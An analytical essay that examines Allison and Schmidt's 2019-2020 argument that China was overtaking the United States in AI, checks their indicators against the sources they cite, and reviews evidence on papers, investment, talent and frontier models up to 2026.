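# Graham Allison and Eric Schmidt on whether China is winning the AI race

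## The three texts and their central claim

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, argued that China had caught up with the United States in applying artificial intelligence (AI) and would overtake it within a decade unless Americans mounted a national effort. Allison made the case alone in a magazine essay at the end of 2019, then with Schmidt in a Harvard research paper and a newspaper column in August 2020. Talk of an "AI arms race" was only a few years old. Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding noted in *Beyond The AI Arms Race* (2018) that the phrase returned fewer than 300 Google results before 2016 and more than 50,000 by November 2018.

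### The authors and the Chinese plan

Allison has taught at Harvard for five decades and, according to the Belfer Center's *Graham Allison* profile, works chiefly on nuclear weapons, Russia, China and decision-making. He used to direct the Belfer Center, Harvard's institute for science and international affairs. His book *Destined for War* describes "Thucydides's Trap", named after the Greek historian, as the danger created when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. In a talk that the Carnegie Council published in November 2017, he said that war does not always follow. He treats AI as a decisive contest within the larger rivalry between the United States and China.

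Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011. By late 2017 he was executive chairman of its parent company, Alphabet, and chaired the Defense Innovation Board, an outside panel that advises the Pentagon. He later chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up in 2018.

The forecast that writers often credit to Schmidt came from the Chinese government. In March 2016 a Google system beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, in front of more than 280 million mostly Chinese viewers. In July 2017 the Chinese government published a national AI plan. Brookings' *US China relations in the age of artificial intelligence* summarizes its targets as catching up by 2020, achieving major breakthroughs by 2025 and becoming a global leader by 2030. Schmidt described the plan on November 1, 2017 at a summit of the Center for a New American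 Security (CNAS), a defense think tank. In CNAS's transcript, *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), he says that China will have caught up by 2020, will be "better than us" by 2025 and will dominate the AI industries by 2030, then adds that this is what the Chinese government said.

Schmidt's paraphrase was stronger than the plan, which aimed for a "world-leading" level in some fields of AI by 2025, as he and Allison noted in a footnote three years later. The headlines of Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) and Military.com's *Google Exec* (2017) also dropped the attribution to the plan and presented the 2025 date as his own prediction. A year later, Zwetsloot and colleagues quoted the whole timetable as his warning.

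Schmidt gave his own forecast that day when an audience member asked for one. He assumed that "our lead will continue over the next five years" while China caught up extremely quickly, so that the two countries would then "possibly" be at about the same level. He found it hard to see how China could have passed the United States by then. His forecast implied rough parity in late 2022 at the earliest, and any overtaking after that. Allison's essay used a very similar five-year formula two years later.

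### One text, two bylines

The essay, *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?*, is from *The National Interest*, an American foreign-policy magazine. Allison wrote it in the last weeks of 2019. In it, he quotes Defense Secretary Mark Esper's remarks of November 5 as recent and refers to 2019 as "this year" throughout. The magazine printed the essay in its January 2020 issue as *The Clash of AI Superpowers*, with Allison as sole author.

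Allison says in the first sentence that he has spent a year collaborating with "a prominent leader in the technology industry", and at the end he thanks this person, who had asked for anonymity. The essay is written in the first person plural and mentions that "one of the authors" visited the Chinese facial-recognition company SenseTime, although it has only one byline. Schmidt appears by name as a third party. Allison quotes him as a former Google chief executive who believes that the Soviet Union might have won the Cold War if it had had Amazon's data tools, and later names him as chair of the NSCAI, whose work Allison hopes to help with his advice.

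In August 2020 the Belfer Center published *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* under both men's names. It repeats the earlier text almost word for word, adding section headings, 58 footnotes and light updates. "One of the authors" has become "Graham". Allison had credited his unnamed partner with "decades of experience advancing frontier technologies", which the paper attributes to a "we" that includes Schmidt. The paper still quotes Schmidt in the third person, so he cites himself as an outside authority. Five of the new footnotes quote an interim report by the commission he chaired.

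There is a strong case that Schmidt was the anonymous partner all along, although neither man says so in any of the three texts. In the 2020 paper they write that they have been collaborating "over the past year", a period that begins before the essay came out, though they may have left the phrase unchanged from the earlier version. The five-year forecast closely follows what Schmidt had told the CNAS audience. In *The Great Tech Rivalry*, Allison, Klyman and colleagues (2021) also call China a "full-spectrum peer competitor" and attribute the phrase to Schmidt, although it had appeared in the essay that Allison signed alone. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they cite the jointly signed paper and a 2021 column by Schmidt, and may just have followed the later bylines.

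If the inference is right, Schmidt helped write, uncredited, an essay advising the federal commission he headed, and readers in 2019 had no way of knowing that the quotation from him was not independent support. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but the essay, the paper and Schmidt's speeches should count as roughly one repeated judgment rather than as several experts arriving at the same view.

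Much of the picture of China comes from Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwanese-American investor who once led Google China and published *AI Superpowers* in 2018. Allison relies on the book for the story of how the Go defeat moved President Xi Jinping to set targets for AI dominance. He also borrows Lee's language. Lee's "age of implementation" becomes Allison's "era of implementation", and Lee's descriptions of China as the "Saudi Arabia of data" and of its "hungry entrepreneurs" reappear in nearly the same words. *Explained*, The National Interest's reply to the essay, notes that Allison draws "heavily on Kai-Fu Lee's basic thesis".

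Lee had a financial interest in the subject. His firm was a leading investor in Chinese AI start-ups, as Allison discloses when he reports that Lee showed him around Beijing's technology district. The book had also met serious criticism by then. Zwetsloot and two colleagues, including Jeffrey Ding, admired much of it but thought the chapters on the rivalry between the two countries were the weakest, with an "overly rosy portrayal of China's AI capabilities". Allison and Schmidt cite Ding in the 2020 footnotes, but only for the wording of China's official targets.

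### Four key points

Allison opens the essay with four key points, and the two men repeat them in the paper with barely a word changed:

1. Americans misjudge China. Most believe that their country's technological lead is unassailable, and many national-security officials and analysts hold that China will never rise above the rank of "near-peer competitor" in AI. Both groups are wrong, Allison argues, because China already counts as a "full-spectrum peer competitor", in commercial uses of the technology as well as in national-security ones.
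2. The Chinese Communist Party wants AI for more than economic growth. It has 1.4 billion people to govern, and AI might let it escape the fate that Americans expect for authoritarian governments and offer other countries a model that works better than "today's dysfunctional democracies".
3. Machines far more intelligent than humans would bring special and perhaps unique risks. Technologists and strategists will have to work together on them, as an earlier generation did to prevent nuclear war.
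4. Size, data and national determination have allowed China to close the gap over the past decade, and it is on course to overtake the United States in the next one. The United States can still win if it wakes up and mobilizes.

The first and last of these texts claim that China is winning, and the first bases its claim on the difference between two terms. A near-peer competitor is a rival that is close but still behind. A full-spectrum peer competitor, as Allison uses the term, is an equal across the whole range of uses, from payment apps to weapons. He never defines it more exactly. "Full-spectrum" covers applications of AI but not everything that goes into making it, so he can also expect the United States to keep its lead in advanced semiconductors, quantum computing and enterprise software for a decade.

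The labels conflict with a statement a few pages later, where Allison writes that the United States still has a narrow lead. In ordinary usage, a country that trails narrowly is a near-peer. The most charitable reading stresses the word "never". Allison would then be disagreeing with people who thought China could not catch up, and "peer" would mean that China is now in the same class and moving faster. That claim is sensible, but much weaker than the equality today that he asserts in his first key point.

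### The forecast and its dates

The forecast comes near the end. Allison writes that "our best judgment" is that, on the current trajectory, the United States will "maintain a narrow lead over the next five years" and China will "then catch up and pass us quickly thereafter". The five years run to the end of 2024 if counted from the essay, or to August 2025 if counted from the paper, which repeats the sentence unchanged. The fourth key point, that China will overtake the United States in the decade ahead, is looser and allows until the end of 2029 or August 2030, about when the Chinese government aimed to lead.

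The two men probably did not mean to move the date by eight months, because they revised the text unevenly for 2020. They updated Henry Kissinger's age from 96 to 97, but still wrote that Jeff Bezos had made a January 2019 remark "this year". They may well have kept the five-year sentence without re-examining it. In that case, their judgment applies to the end of 2024, and August 2025 is only the latest date that the wording they signed allows. Including Schmidt's remarks of 2017, this was the third statement in under three years that the American lead would last about five more years.

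Schmidt was also more cautious under his own name. Allison and colleagues quote two statements he made in early 2020, after the essay and before the paper. In testimony to a House committee in January, he described China as "aggressively trying to close our lead in emerging technologies". In *The New York Times* in February, he wrote that unless the trends changed, America would face a rival with better research and wider deployment of new technologies "in the 2030s". Both statements concern technology in general, so they do not contradict a faster forecast for AI, but neither suggests that he expected China to pass the United States in AI around 2025.

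The forecast is hard to score for two reasons. First, Allison and Schmidt list many indicators but do not choose one, or a weighting of several, to determine whether China has passed America. Second, the forecast assumes the current trajectory continues, so if China failed to pass America on time, a defender could always answer that America had changed course.

### The column

Schmidt and Allison, now listed in that order, published *Is China Winning the AI Race?* with Project Syndicate in the same month as the paper. Project Syndicate distributes opinion columns to newspapers around the world, and The ASEAN Post was among those that reprinted this one. The column condenses much of the paper, including the peer-competitor claim, but omits the forecast. Instead, they write that China is "not just on a trajectory to overtake the US" but "already surpassing US capabilities where it matters most".

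Allison and Schmidt's new evidence comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. China locked down the 60 million people of Hubei province, used algorithms to track residents' movements, and used health codes on phone apps to decide who had to quarantine. In the United States, they write, AI served mainly as a buzzword. They offer no figures separating the effect of the software from the effect of the lockdown, so the example shows that China's government was willing to use such tools on a huge scale but gives little evidence of how well they worked.

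Taken at face value, the column and the paper contradict each other, because a country that will hold a narrow lead for another five years has not already lost it. Even in the column, Allison and Schmidt urge Americans to "sustain the US lead in AI", which implies that the lead still exists. The two statements are compatible only if they are about different things. The most natural reading is that China is ahead in using AI, while America is ahead in research, chips and top talent, and therefore still slightly ahead overall. This reading has support in the paper, where Allison and Schmidt write that China has already overtaken the United States in many cases, from facial recognition to financial technology.

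Even this reading barely fits, because according to the paper's first paragraph, China has yet to overtake the United States "in applying AI", which is deployment. The column's claim fits only if it is narrowed further, to particular products and what a state can do with them in an emergency.

The phrase "where it matters most" also drops a condition. In the paper, whether China or America has the advantage depends on what kind of decade is coming. The paper favors China if progress comes mainly from implementation, which means building known techniques into products and services. It favors the United States if the big advances come from breakthroughs, which are new techniques on the scale of deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI. The newspaper text presents the first case as settled fact.

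## The indicators used to show that China had caught up

Allison and Schmidt support the peer-competitor claim with what they call leading indicators, under six headings: product markets, financial markets, research publications and patents, international competitions, talent, and "national operating environments", meaning the laws, policies and public attitudes that help or hinder AI. Allison named sources for only a few of the figures in his National Interest essay. The footnotes in the Belfer Center paper let readers check many of the others for the first time, and some of those figures fail the check.

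Most of the figures measure inputs, such as graduates and investment, or commercial results, such as users and market share. Few measure how well AI systems perform. A country can do well on inputs or commercial results for reasons unrelated to AI, so each figure needs an argument connecting it to AI ability, and Allison and Schmidt rarely give one.

### Products and their users

Allison and Schmidt start with mobile payments. WeChat Pay, run by the Chinese internet company Tencent, has 900 million Chinese users, while Apple Pay has 22 million in the United States, and Chinese consumers spend $50 by phone for every dollar that Americans spend. These figures show that China largely skipped credit cards and that Tencent holds detailed records of what people buy, but they are very little evidence of how good Tencent's AI is.

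The choice of Apple Pay also makes the gap look larger. Castro, McLaughlin and Chivot (2019), in *Who Is Winning the AI Race*, a comparison for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, counted everyone who used mobile payments of any kind in 2018 and found 525 million people in China and 55 million in the United States. A lead of nearly ten to one is still huge, but Allison and Schmidt's figures imply forty-one to one. Their 900 million also exceeds the 525 million users of all Chinese services combined, so it may be the number of accounts rather than active users.

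Allison and Schmidt's best evidence is face recognition. In 2018 the US government's standards agency, NIST, tested algorithms from around the world, and Chinese teams took the top five places. This independent test measured AI performance directly, though only on one narrow task. Allison and Schmidt add that the United States had "essentially conceded the race" because of privacy concerns. If so, the result partly reflects how much each country wanted the technology.

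The speech-recognition figures have weaker support. Allison and Schmidt say that iFlytek, a Chinese voice-recognition company they compare with Apple's Siri, has 700 million users, but their source is a press release for a trade show. They cite a blog post by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis for the claim that iFlytek "regularly beats" teams from Google, Microsoft and MIT. Their other product examples are the drone maker DJI, with 70 percent of the world market, and Huawei, with 28 percent of the market for telecom equipment. These market shares mostly reflect China's strength in making electronics. Huawei's 5G networks can carry data for AI systems without containing any advanced AI.

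Allison and Schmidt also chose products from the part of the economy where China looked strongest. In *Smart Money on Chinese Advances in AI*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Carter and Crumpler (2019) agreed that Chinese consumer apps were among the best in the world. But they thought the larger gains would come from AI in ordinary businesses and traditional industries, where they found low rates of digitization, slow cloud adoption and data of uncertain quality.

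### The venture capital figure

Allison and Schmidt write that Chinese start-ups received half of the world's venture capital for AI in 2018 and American ones 40 percent. The MIT Technology Review article they cite gives the split for 2017, not 2018. China received 48 percent of the worldwide total of $15.2 billion that year, and the United States received 38 percent. The article's headline refers to "last year", which may explain the mistake.

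Dating the figure a year late affects Allison and Schmidt's argument because it makes a one-year peak look like the current state of the market. Castro and colleagues found that Chinese start-ups raised more than American ones in 2017, but not in 2016 or 2018. Over 2017 and 2018 together, American AI firms raised about $16.9 billion and Chinese firms $13.5 billion.

Even a correct figure would reflect only what investors expected. The Chinese money was also concentrated in fewer, larger deals, with 390 averaging about $35 million, compared with 1,270 American deals averaging about $13 million. A few large deals could therefore change the Chinese total substantially.

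Allison and Schmidt add that five of the top ten AI start-ups were American and five Chinese, and that nine of the world's twenty most valuable internet companies were Chinese, up from two five years earlier. Castro and colleagues point out that China's internet companies succeeded partly because China shut out American firms, so the Chinese companies' valuations reflect a protected home market as well as good technology.

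### Papers, patents and supercomputers

The most careful evidence in the paper is a research forecast from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an American research institute. In *China May Overtake US in AI Research*, published in March 2019, Cady and Etzioni ranked more than two million AI papers by citations within each year. The American share of the most-cited 10 percent had fallen from 47 percent in 1982 to 29 percent in 2018, while China's had climbed to 26.5 percent. They fitted straight lines to the last five years of data and projected that China would pass the United States in the most-cited half of papers in 2019, in the top 10 percent in 2020 and in the top 1 percent by 2025.

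Allison and Schmidt call Cady and Etzioni's assessment "authoritative" but omit its main condition, that current trends continue, and write that by 2025 the United States "will fall to second". The projection also runs seven years into the future from only five years of data. Cady and Etzioni called raw citation counts noisy and planned to examine whether researchers favor work by their compatriots, a bias that would raise China's numbers as its research community grew.

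China's AI research looked weaker at the time when measured by average citations per paper rather than by totals. In 2016, according to Castro and colleagues, American AI papers received 83 percent more citations than the world average, and Chinese papers received 6 percent fewer. Both findings can be right, since a country that publishes enough papers can produce many of the best ones along with many that are rarely cited.

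The patent figures have the same problem. China filed 2.5 times as many AI patents as the United States in 2018, though Allison and Schmidt concede that raw numbers need "a grain of salt". The numbers need much more caution than that, because Castro and colleagues counted 28,031 highly cited American patent families (groups of filings for one invention) and 691 Chinese ones from 1960 to 2018. But that count is biased against China, because older patents have had longer to collect citations.

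For hardware, Allison and Schmidt report that China had 219 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers in 2019 and the United States had 116. They cite an announcement by TOP500, which ranks these machines twice a year, whose headline ends "US Holds on to Performance Advantage". American machines were more powerful on average and supplied 37.8 percent of the list's total performance, against China's 31.9 percent. HPCwire (2019) pointed out that most of the Chinese entries were web-scale or cloud systems. TOP500 also ranks machines by a general mathematical benchmark that does not test AI.

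The numbers are slightly out of date. The November 2019 list cited in the footnote has 227 Chinese machines and 118 American ones, while 219 is the June figure. This error is harmless, since correcting it would help their case a little, but leaving out the performance shares is more serious.

They also correctly note that China's top machine ran on domestic processors, whereas its supercomputers had previously relied on American chips. But Intel supplied the processors for 470 of the 500 systems on that list. Even if the other 30 were all in China, 197 of its 227 machines still used an American company's processors.

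### Contests and graduates

China has won 84 gold medals at the International Olympiad in Informatics, against 52 for the United States. The contestants are secondary-school students solving programming problems, so the medals are a sign of future talent but don't measure either country's AI.

Allison and Schmidt's main example is Go, but they confuse two players. They write that Google's AlphaGo Master beat Lee Sedol in 2017 and that Tencent's program, Fine Art, beat him eight months later despite giving him a two-turn head start. Elsewhere in the paper they correctly date Lee's defeat to 2016. The 2017 opponent was Ke Jie, China's top player, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer beats Chinese champion in game of Go* reported at the time. Ke was also the player who lost to Fine Art in January 2018, according to the International Go Federation.

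Correcting who played in each match doesn't change the point. Less than two years after Lee's defeat, Tencent had built a program that could give one of the best players in the world a head start and win. That is good evidence that Chinese companies could quickly reproduce a landmark result, but it doesn't indicate who would produce the next one.

On talent, Allison and Schmidt rely mainly on totals. China graduates 1.3 million students a year in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), against 300,000 in the United States, and 185,000 computer scientists against 65,000. They also say that China has four times America's population. The two countries therefore produce about the same number of STEM graduates per head, and China produces fewer computer scientists per head.

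The total number of graduates still matters in a contest between countries, provided the graduates are comparable. Prashant Loyalka and his collaborators tested final-year computer science students in four countries and found that the Americans did clearly better, as described in IEEE Spectrum's *U.S. Students Have Achieved World Domination in Computer Science Skills—for Now*. The gap was smaller at elite universities, but China's elite programs produced only about half as many graduates as American ones.

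Among established researchers, the American lead was much larger. According to figures used by Castro and colleagues, 10,295 authors at 21 leading AI conferences in 2018 worked in the United States and 2,525 in China. Allison and Schmidt partly accept that this is the better measure. In their advice to policymakers, they write that the brightest 0.0001 percent of individuals "make the difference", which is about 7,700 people worldwide. If that is right, millions of extra graduates are weak evidence that China has caught up.

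Allison and Schmidt cite one figure about keeping talent, that four out of five Chinese students abroad now return home. But Carter and Crumpler found that China struggled to retain its elite researchers, who tended to prefer American and other foreign institutions. Both can be true if the strongest students were the most likely to stay abroad.

### The survey on personal data

Most of the evidence on the national operating environment describes Chinese policy: subsidies, performance targets, and government data for favored companies. The only statistic comparing the two countries is about privacy. Allison and Schmidt write that equal numbers of Americans are very willing and very unwilling to share personal data, even where sharing would clearly benefit public health and safety. They say that in China, willing people outnumber unwilling ones by five to one.

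Allison and Schmidt cite a survey by the market-research company GfK (2017), which asked internet users in 17 countries whether they would share personal data "in exchange for benefits or rewards like lower costs or personalized service". They report the ratios fairly. GfK found 38 percent firmly willing and 8 percent firmly unwilling in China, compared with 25 and 23 percent in the United States. But the question was about commercial rewards and did not mention public safety, and 54 percent of the Chinese respondents took neither firm position.

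This does more harm than the mix-up over Go because the figure supports the claim that many Chinese "embrace" what Americans would call a surveillance state. Someone who would give a company their driving records for a lower price may be unwilling to give them to the police.

### A different scorecard

Castro and colleagues compared many of the same things in August 2019, a few months before Allison's essay, and ranked the United States first. They chose 30 metrics, gave each a number of points, and usually divided those points among China, the European Union and the United States in proportion to their figures. The United States scored 44.2 out of 100, China 32.3 and the European Union 23.5.

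| Category | Points available | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talent | 15 | 6.7 | 2.1 |
| Research | 15 | 7.6 | 3.6 |
| Development (start-ups, funding, patents) | 25 | 14.9 | 4.8 |
| Hardware | 10 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Data | 25 | 8.1 | 11.6 |
| Adoption | 10 | 1.0 | 7.7 |

The two studies differ more in their conclusions than in their facts. Castro and colleagues use the same supercomputer counts, 219 and 116, but also include each country's share of total performance. Much of the disagreement comes from how the categories are weighted. Data and adoption, the two categories China wins, carry 35 of the 100 points. If they carried 54 and the relative scores stayed the same, the two countries would tie, and with more than 54, China would lead.

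Allison and Schmidt thought the decade would reward putting known techniques to work, and anyone who agrees has a reason to weight data and adoption that heavily. Castro and colleagues also set their weights by judgment. Adjusting for the size of the workforce changes the result again, raising the American score to 58.2 and dropping China to third place with 17.5. This adjustment makes sense for comparing how intensively economies use AI, but it is a poor measure of national power.

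Even China's lead in adoption depends on the measure. Castro and colleagues report that 32 percent of Chinese firms were adopting AI, against 22 percent of American ones. This is hard to reconcile with the slow digitization that Carter and Crumpler described a month later. In its 2021 update, *Who Is Winning the AI Race*, the Center for Data Innovation nevertheless expected China to close the gap with the United States eventually.

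A 2026 article in American Affairs argues that selective indicators can also lead Americans to underrate China. In its account, Americans judge the race by their preferred measures, such as benchmark scores and the size of data centers, while China wins markets with cheap products that are good enough.

### Three indicators since 2020

**Papers.** The Allen Institute forecast has held up well, as far as anyone can check. Poleg's *U.S. vs. China in Highly Cited AI Research* finds that China has passed the United States in the most-cited tenth of AI papers, though the data stop at 2022 because citations take years to build up. Hung's *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) also finds that China has recently held the largest share of high-impact papers.

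The top 1 percent is harder to judge. The nearest evidence is in the AI Index, an annual survey by a Stanford University institute, which found that China's share of the 100 most-cited AI papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024 (Stanford HAI, 2026). That is a far smaller group than the top 1 percent, which was about 1,400 papers in 2018, and a share of 41 does not guarantee first place. A firm judgment on the papers of 2025 will have to wait until they have had time to gather citations.

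Estimates of China's share of AI publications differ widely. Hung puts it at nearly 36 percent in 2025, while CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (2026), a summary of the AI Index, gives 17.8 percent. Hung's source could assign a country to only about half of the publications, and 36 percent of half is about 18 percent, so the two figures may differ mainly because they use different denominators. National counts also obscure a lot of joint work between countries. China is the strongest collaborator of AI researchers in the United States, Britain and the European Union, according to Ellis (2025), in *New report shows China dominates in AI research*.

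Papers were also becoming a less reliable measure of AI ability as China took the lead in publishing them. Hung suggests that part of American research has moved into company laboratories, whose work is less likely to appear in publication databases. Companies produced more than 90 percent of notable AI models in 2025, and Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic details of some of their largest systems. The United States produced 50 notable models that year, compared with China's 30.

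**Investment.** The trend in investment went against Allison and Schmidt. Private AI investment in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times China's $12.4 billion, according to CIW. These figures exaggerate the gap because they exclude the guidance funds through which the Chinese state backs companies. Even so, China no longer has the lead it held in 2017. Investment has also been a poor guide to results, since Stanford HAI (2026) put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead of its Chinese rival in March 2026.

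**Talent.** The United States still has by far the most AI researchers, and more arrive than leave. But the number moving there has fallen 89 percent since 2017, and Fortune (2026) reports that the decline sped up sharply in the past year. Allison and Schmidt had considered America's ability to recruit worldwide an advantage that Beijing could not match.

The share of top AI researchers who trained in the United States fell from about 30 percent until 2016 to less than 20 percent since 2020, according to the University of Virginia's *Artificial Intelligence Knowledge Supply Chain*. Among the leading countries for AI research, only China trained more researchers at home.

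A 2025 Hoover Institution study, described in Fortune, found that nearly all the researchers behind the five foundational papers of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had studied or trained in China. About a quarter had also attended American institutions, and most of those returned to China. Allison and Schmidt were right to watch Chinese universities, but DeepSeek depended on China's ability to train and keep first-rate researchers, which a total of 1.3 million graduates does not measure.

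## Why data, deployment and one-party rule were expected to put China ahead

The indicators only show where the two countries stood around 2019. Allison and Schmidt expected the trend to continue, and China to pass the United States, mainly because of data.

### The data argument

Most commercial AI in 2019 learned from labeled examples. To build face recognition software, a company collected a huge number of photographs, paid people to label who was in each one, and adjusted the software until its answers matched the labels. Software trained on more examples usually made fewer mistakes.

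In the Belfer Center paper, Allison and Schmidt argue that China has far more data for AI systems to learn from, because its population is huge and its companies and government face few of the privacy limits that American firms do. Tencent's payment records are one example of this data. China also has plenty of low-paid workers to clean and label the data, whom they call a "cadre of grunts".

Better applications attract more users, who produce more data. Allison and Schmidt take this loop from an article by Harvard professors Marco Iansiti and Karim Lakhani, who argue that a company with a large network in one sector has a crucial advantage when it moves into another.

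Finally, AI helps the Communist Party watch and manage the population, so the Party has a stronger motive than any democratic government to spread it. Allison and Schmidt describe a "powerful positive feedback loop" between authoritarian rule and AI. More than a hundred large Chinese cities compete to meet official targets by installing road sensors and surveillance cameras. The government has also given four face-recognition firms access to its photos of more than 1.4 billion citizens.

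Allison and Schmidt also cite an unnamed investor's estimate that Chinese face-recognition firms have a million times more images than American ones, which can't be right. Even if the Chinese firms had a thousand images of every citizen, their American rivals would have only 1.4 million in total by this estimate, but Facebook, which ran its own face recognition at the time, stored billions of photos.

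Allison and Schmidt offer the least support for their claim that Party control gives China a national advantage. They compare Xi Jinping, who has 90 million Party members to manage, with Jeff Bezos, who had more than 100 million Amazon Prime members, and suggest that Amazon's methods would suit both. The comparison explains why Xi might want AI. But their forecast also assumes that buying AI for surveillance makes China better at other kinds of AI, and they give no evidence for that.

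### Implementation or breakthroughs

Allison and Schmidt expect data to put China ahead only if the decade is mostly about implementing existing AI. If it brings breakthroughs instead, they favor the United States, because half of the world's leading AI researchers work for American companies.

This condition is sensible, but Allison and Schmidt never say which kind of decade they expect. Their forecast that China will pass the United States assumes a decade of implementation, and they don't defend that assumption.

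They also overlooked a third possibility, that companies would apply known techniques with vastly more compute, as was already happening. In May 2020, a few months before the paper came out, the American company OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model that learned by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text, mostly from the public web. Nobody had to label the text, and any company with enough chips could collect it, so China's payment records and low-paid labelers were little help in building such a model.

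### The test case in Hubei

In the 2020 column, Schmidt and Allison apply the data argument to the pandemic. They credit AI with a "critical role" in enforcing quarantines and tracing contacts, and write that "owing to China's large-scale datasets" Beijing succeeded where Washington failed.

Very little of what Schmidt and Allison describe requires AI. Sealing off a province takes police and roadblocks, and building hospitals takes money and organization. A health code can run on a simple rule, such as quarantining anyone whose phone was recently near a confirmed patient. That requires location records, the authority to combine them, and officials who turn people away at the door. Machine learning might improve the rule, but they give no example of this.

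The pandemic data was also used differently from the data in Allison and Schmidt's main argument. Software that learns from examples improves with more examples. But to trace one patient's contacts, officials need that patient's recent movements, and the records of a billion other people add almost nothing. New Zealand and Vietnam both largely contained the virus in the first half of 2020 without datasets nearly as large as China's.

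Even Schmidt and Allison's comparison for the scale of the lockdown is unreliable. They write that Hubei's 60 million people outnumber the residents of "every state on the US East Coast from Florida to Maine". Florida, Georgia, North Carolina and New York together have more than 60 million, so the claim is true only if they mean each state separately, which would be a much less impressive comparison.

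The case does support the claim that the Chinese state could quickly get data from private companies and make people obey the result. That is a real capability that the United States lacked, but it is mostly administrative.

### Frey and Osborne's reply

Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne had answered Allison by name two months before the column, in *China Won't Win the Race for AI Dominance* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2020). They accept that China used surveillance technology effectively for contact tracing, but call its data advantage "hugely overblown".

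Their first reason is that data mostly help with the problem they were collected for. Records of where people go help with finding people, but not with discovering a drug or building a self-driving car. In *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence*, written for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that January, Imbrie, Kania and Laskai (2020) had similarly found no general data advantage on either side. The largest American technology companies earned most of their revenue abroad and so had more varied users, and the American military had sensors all over the world. China's government struggled to combine datasets held by different companies and levels of government, though the American military had much the same trouble with its own data.

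This objection seriously weakens Allison and Schmidt's argument, because they treat data as a single commodity, like oil. They cite Frey and Osborne's article in footnote 40 of the Belfer Center paper, but only as further reading on America's advantage in breakthroughs, and they never answer the objection about data. A reader who saw only the footnote would think the article supports their argument.

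Frey and Osborne also argue that learning efficiently matters more than having more data. When Google researchers changed pictures of dogs and school buses in ways no person could see, an algorithm that had recognized both classified them as ostriches. AlphaGo played many millions of games against itself to learn what a human learns from far fewer. They suggest that abundant data might even hurt China by tying it to the wrong kind of AI, much as cheap oil helped gasoline cars displace electric ones a century ago.

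Allison and Schmidt wrongly expected data-hungry methods to run into diminishing returns, perhaps badly enough to cause an "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest. Instead, companies kept the methods, added compute, and made enormous progress. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), writing in the research group Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser without human input, for about $1,000 each.

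Finally, Frey and Osborne expected AI to need decentralized experimentation, as electricity had. The large gains from electricity came from competing factories, whose engineers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged production around the flow of work. In 1923 the electrical engineer Charles Steinmetz had instead predicted that a national power grid would lead to socialism, because only a socialist system could manage it. Frey and Osborne argue that planning helps a country copy what others have invented, and that the Soviet Union and Japan both narrowed the gap with the United States this way but never overtook it. They dismiss China's patent totals because a tenth of patents hold about 90 percent of the value.

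Decentralized experimentation did matter, but much of it happened in China. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, Graylin writes that neither government knew much about the Chinese company DeepSeek's work before January 2025. He attributes China's many open-weight models to competition between companies rather than a state plan. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, which make some of the best Chinese models, were not among the five national champions that Allison and Schmidt say Xi chose. Alibaba was one of the five, and its Qwen models are also widely used.

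Allison and Schmidt expected the state's push to be a decisive advantage, yet several of China's strongest AI companies came from outside the state's chosen group. The experiments these companies carried out are also awkward for Frey and Osborne, who thought that censorship and pressure to conform would hold back such work.

### Ding on how technologies spread

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies China's AI industry, thinks the contest depends on a slower process, the spread of AI through economies and armies. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026), he draws on his study of more than ten general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use, as they do electricity. These technologies took decades to spread through economies and armies. Electricity changed armies mainly through communication, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons.

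Ding argues that China has a "diffusion deficit". Its cloud-computing companies are strong, but its businesses as a whole have adopted cloud services at half the American rate. Carter and Crumpler had made a similar point in 2019 about judging China by its consumer apps.

If Ding is right, a five-year forecast of who leads in AI is a poor guide to national power. But AI may spread faster than electricity did, since most offices already have the computers and networks it needs. Ding admits that AI could be different if it speeds up its own development. He responds by citing an OpenAI experiment in which a small team had AI write all the code for a product and, for a time, spent every Friday cleaning up the results. This is weak evidence about whole economies because it comes from a single team.

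He also doubts that China's progress would entrench authoritarian rule around the world. He points out that many people once expected the internet to spread democracy, and he thinks the new fear is the same mistake in reverse. This counts against Allison and Schmidt's suggestion that AI will give the Party a model of government that other leaders want to copy, but it doesn't settle whether AI strengthens the Party at home.

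### The gap in frontier models

Recent estimates all put American companies ahead, by between two and nine months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached the score of the best open-weight one. On December 3, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newest Claude model scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

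The lag Raschka measures grows every day until the next release. It was only 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights on November 4. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the real American lead could be larger or smaller.

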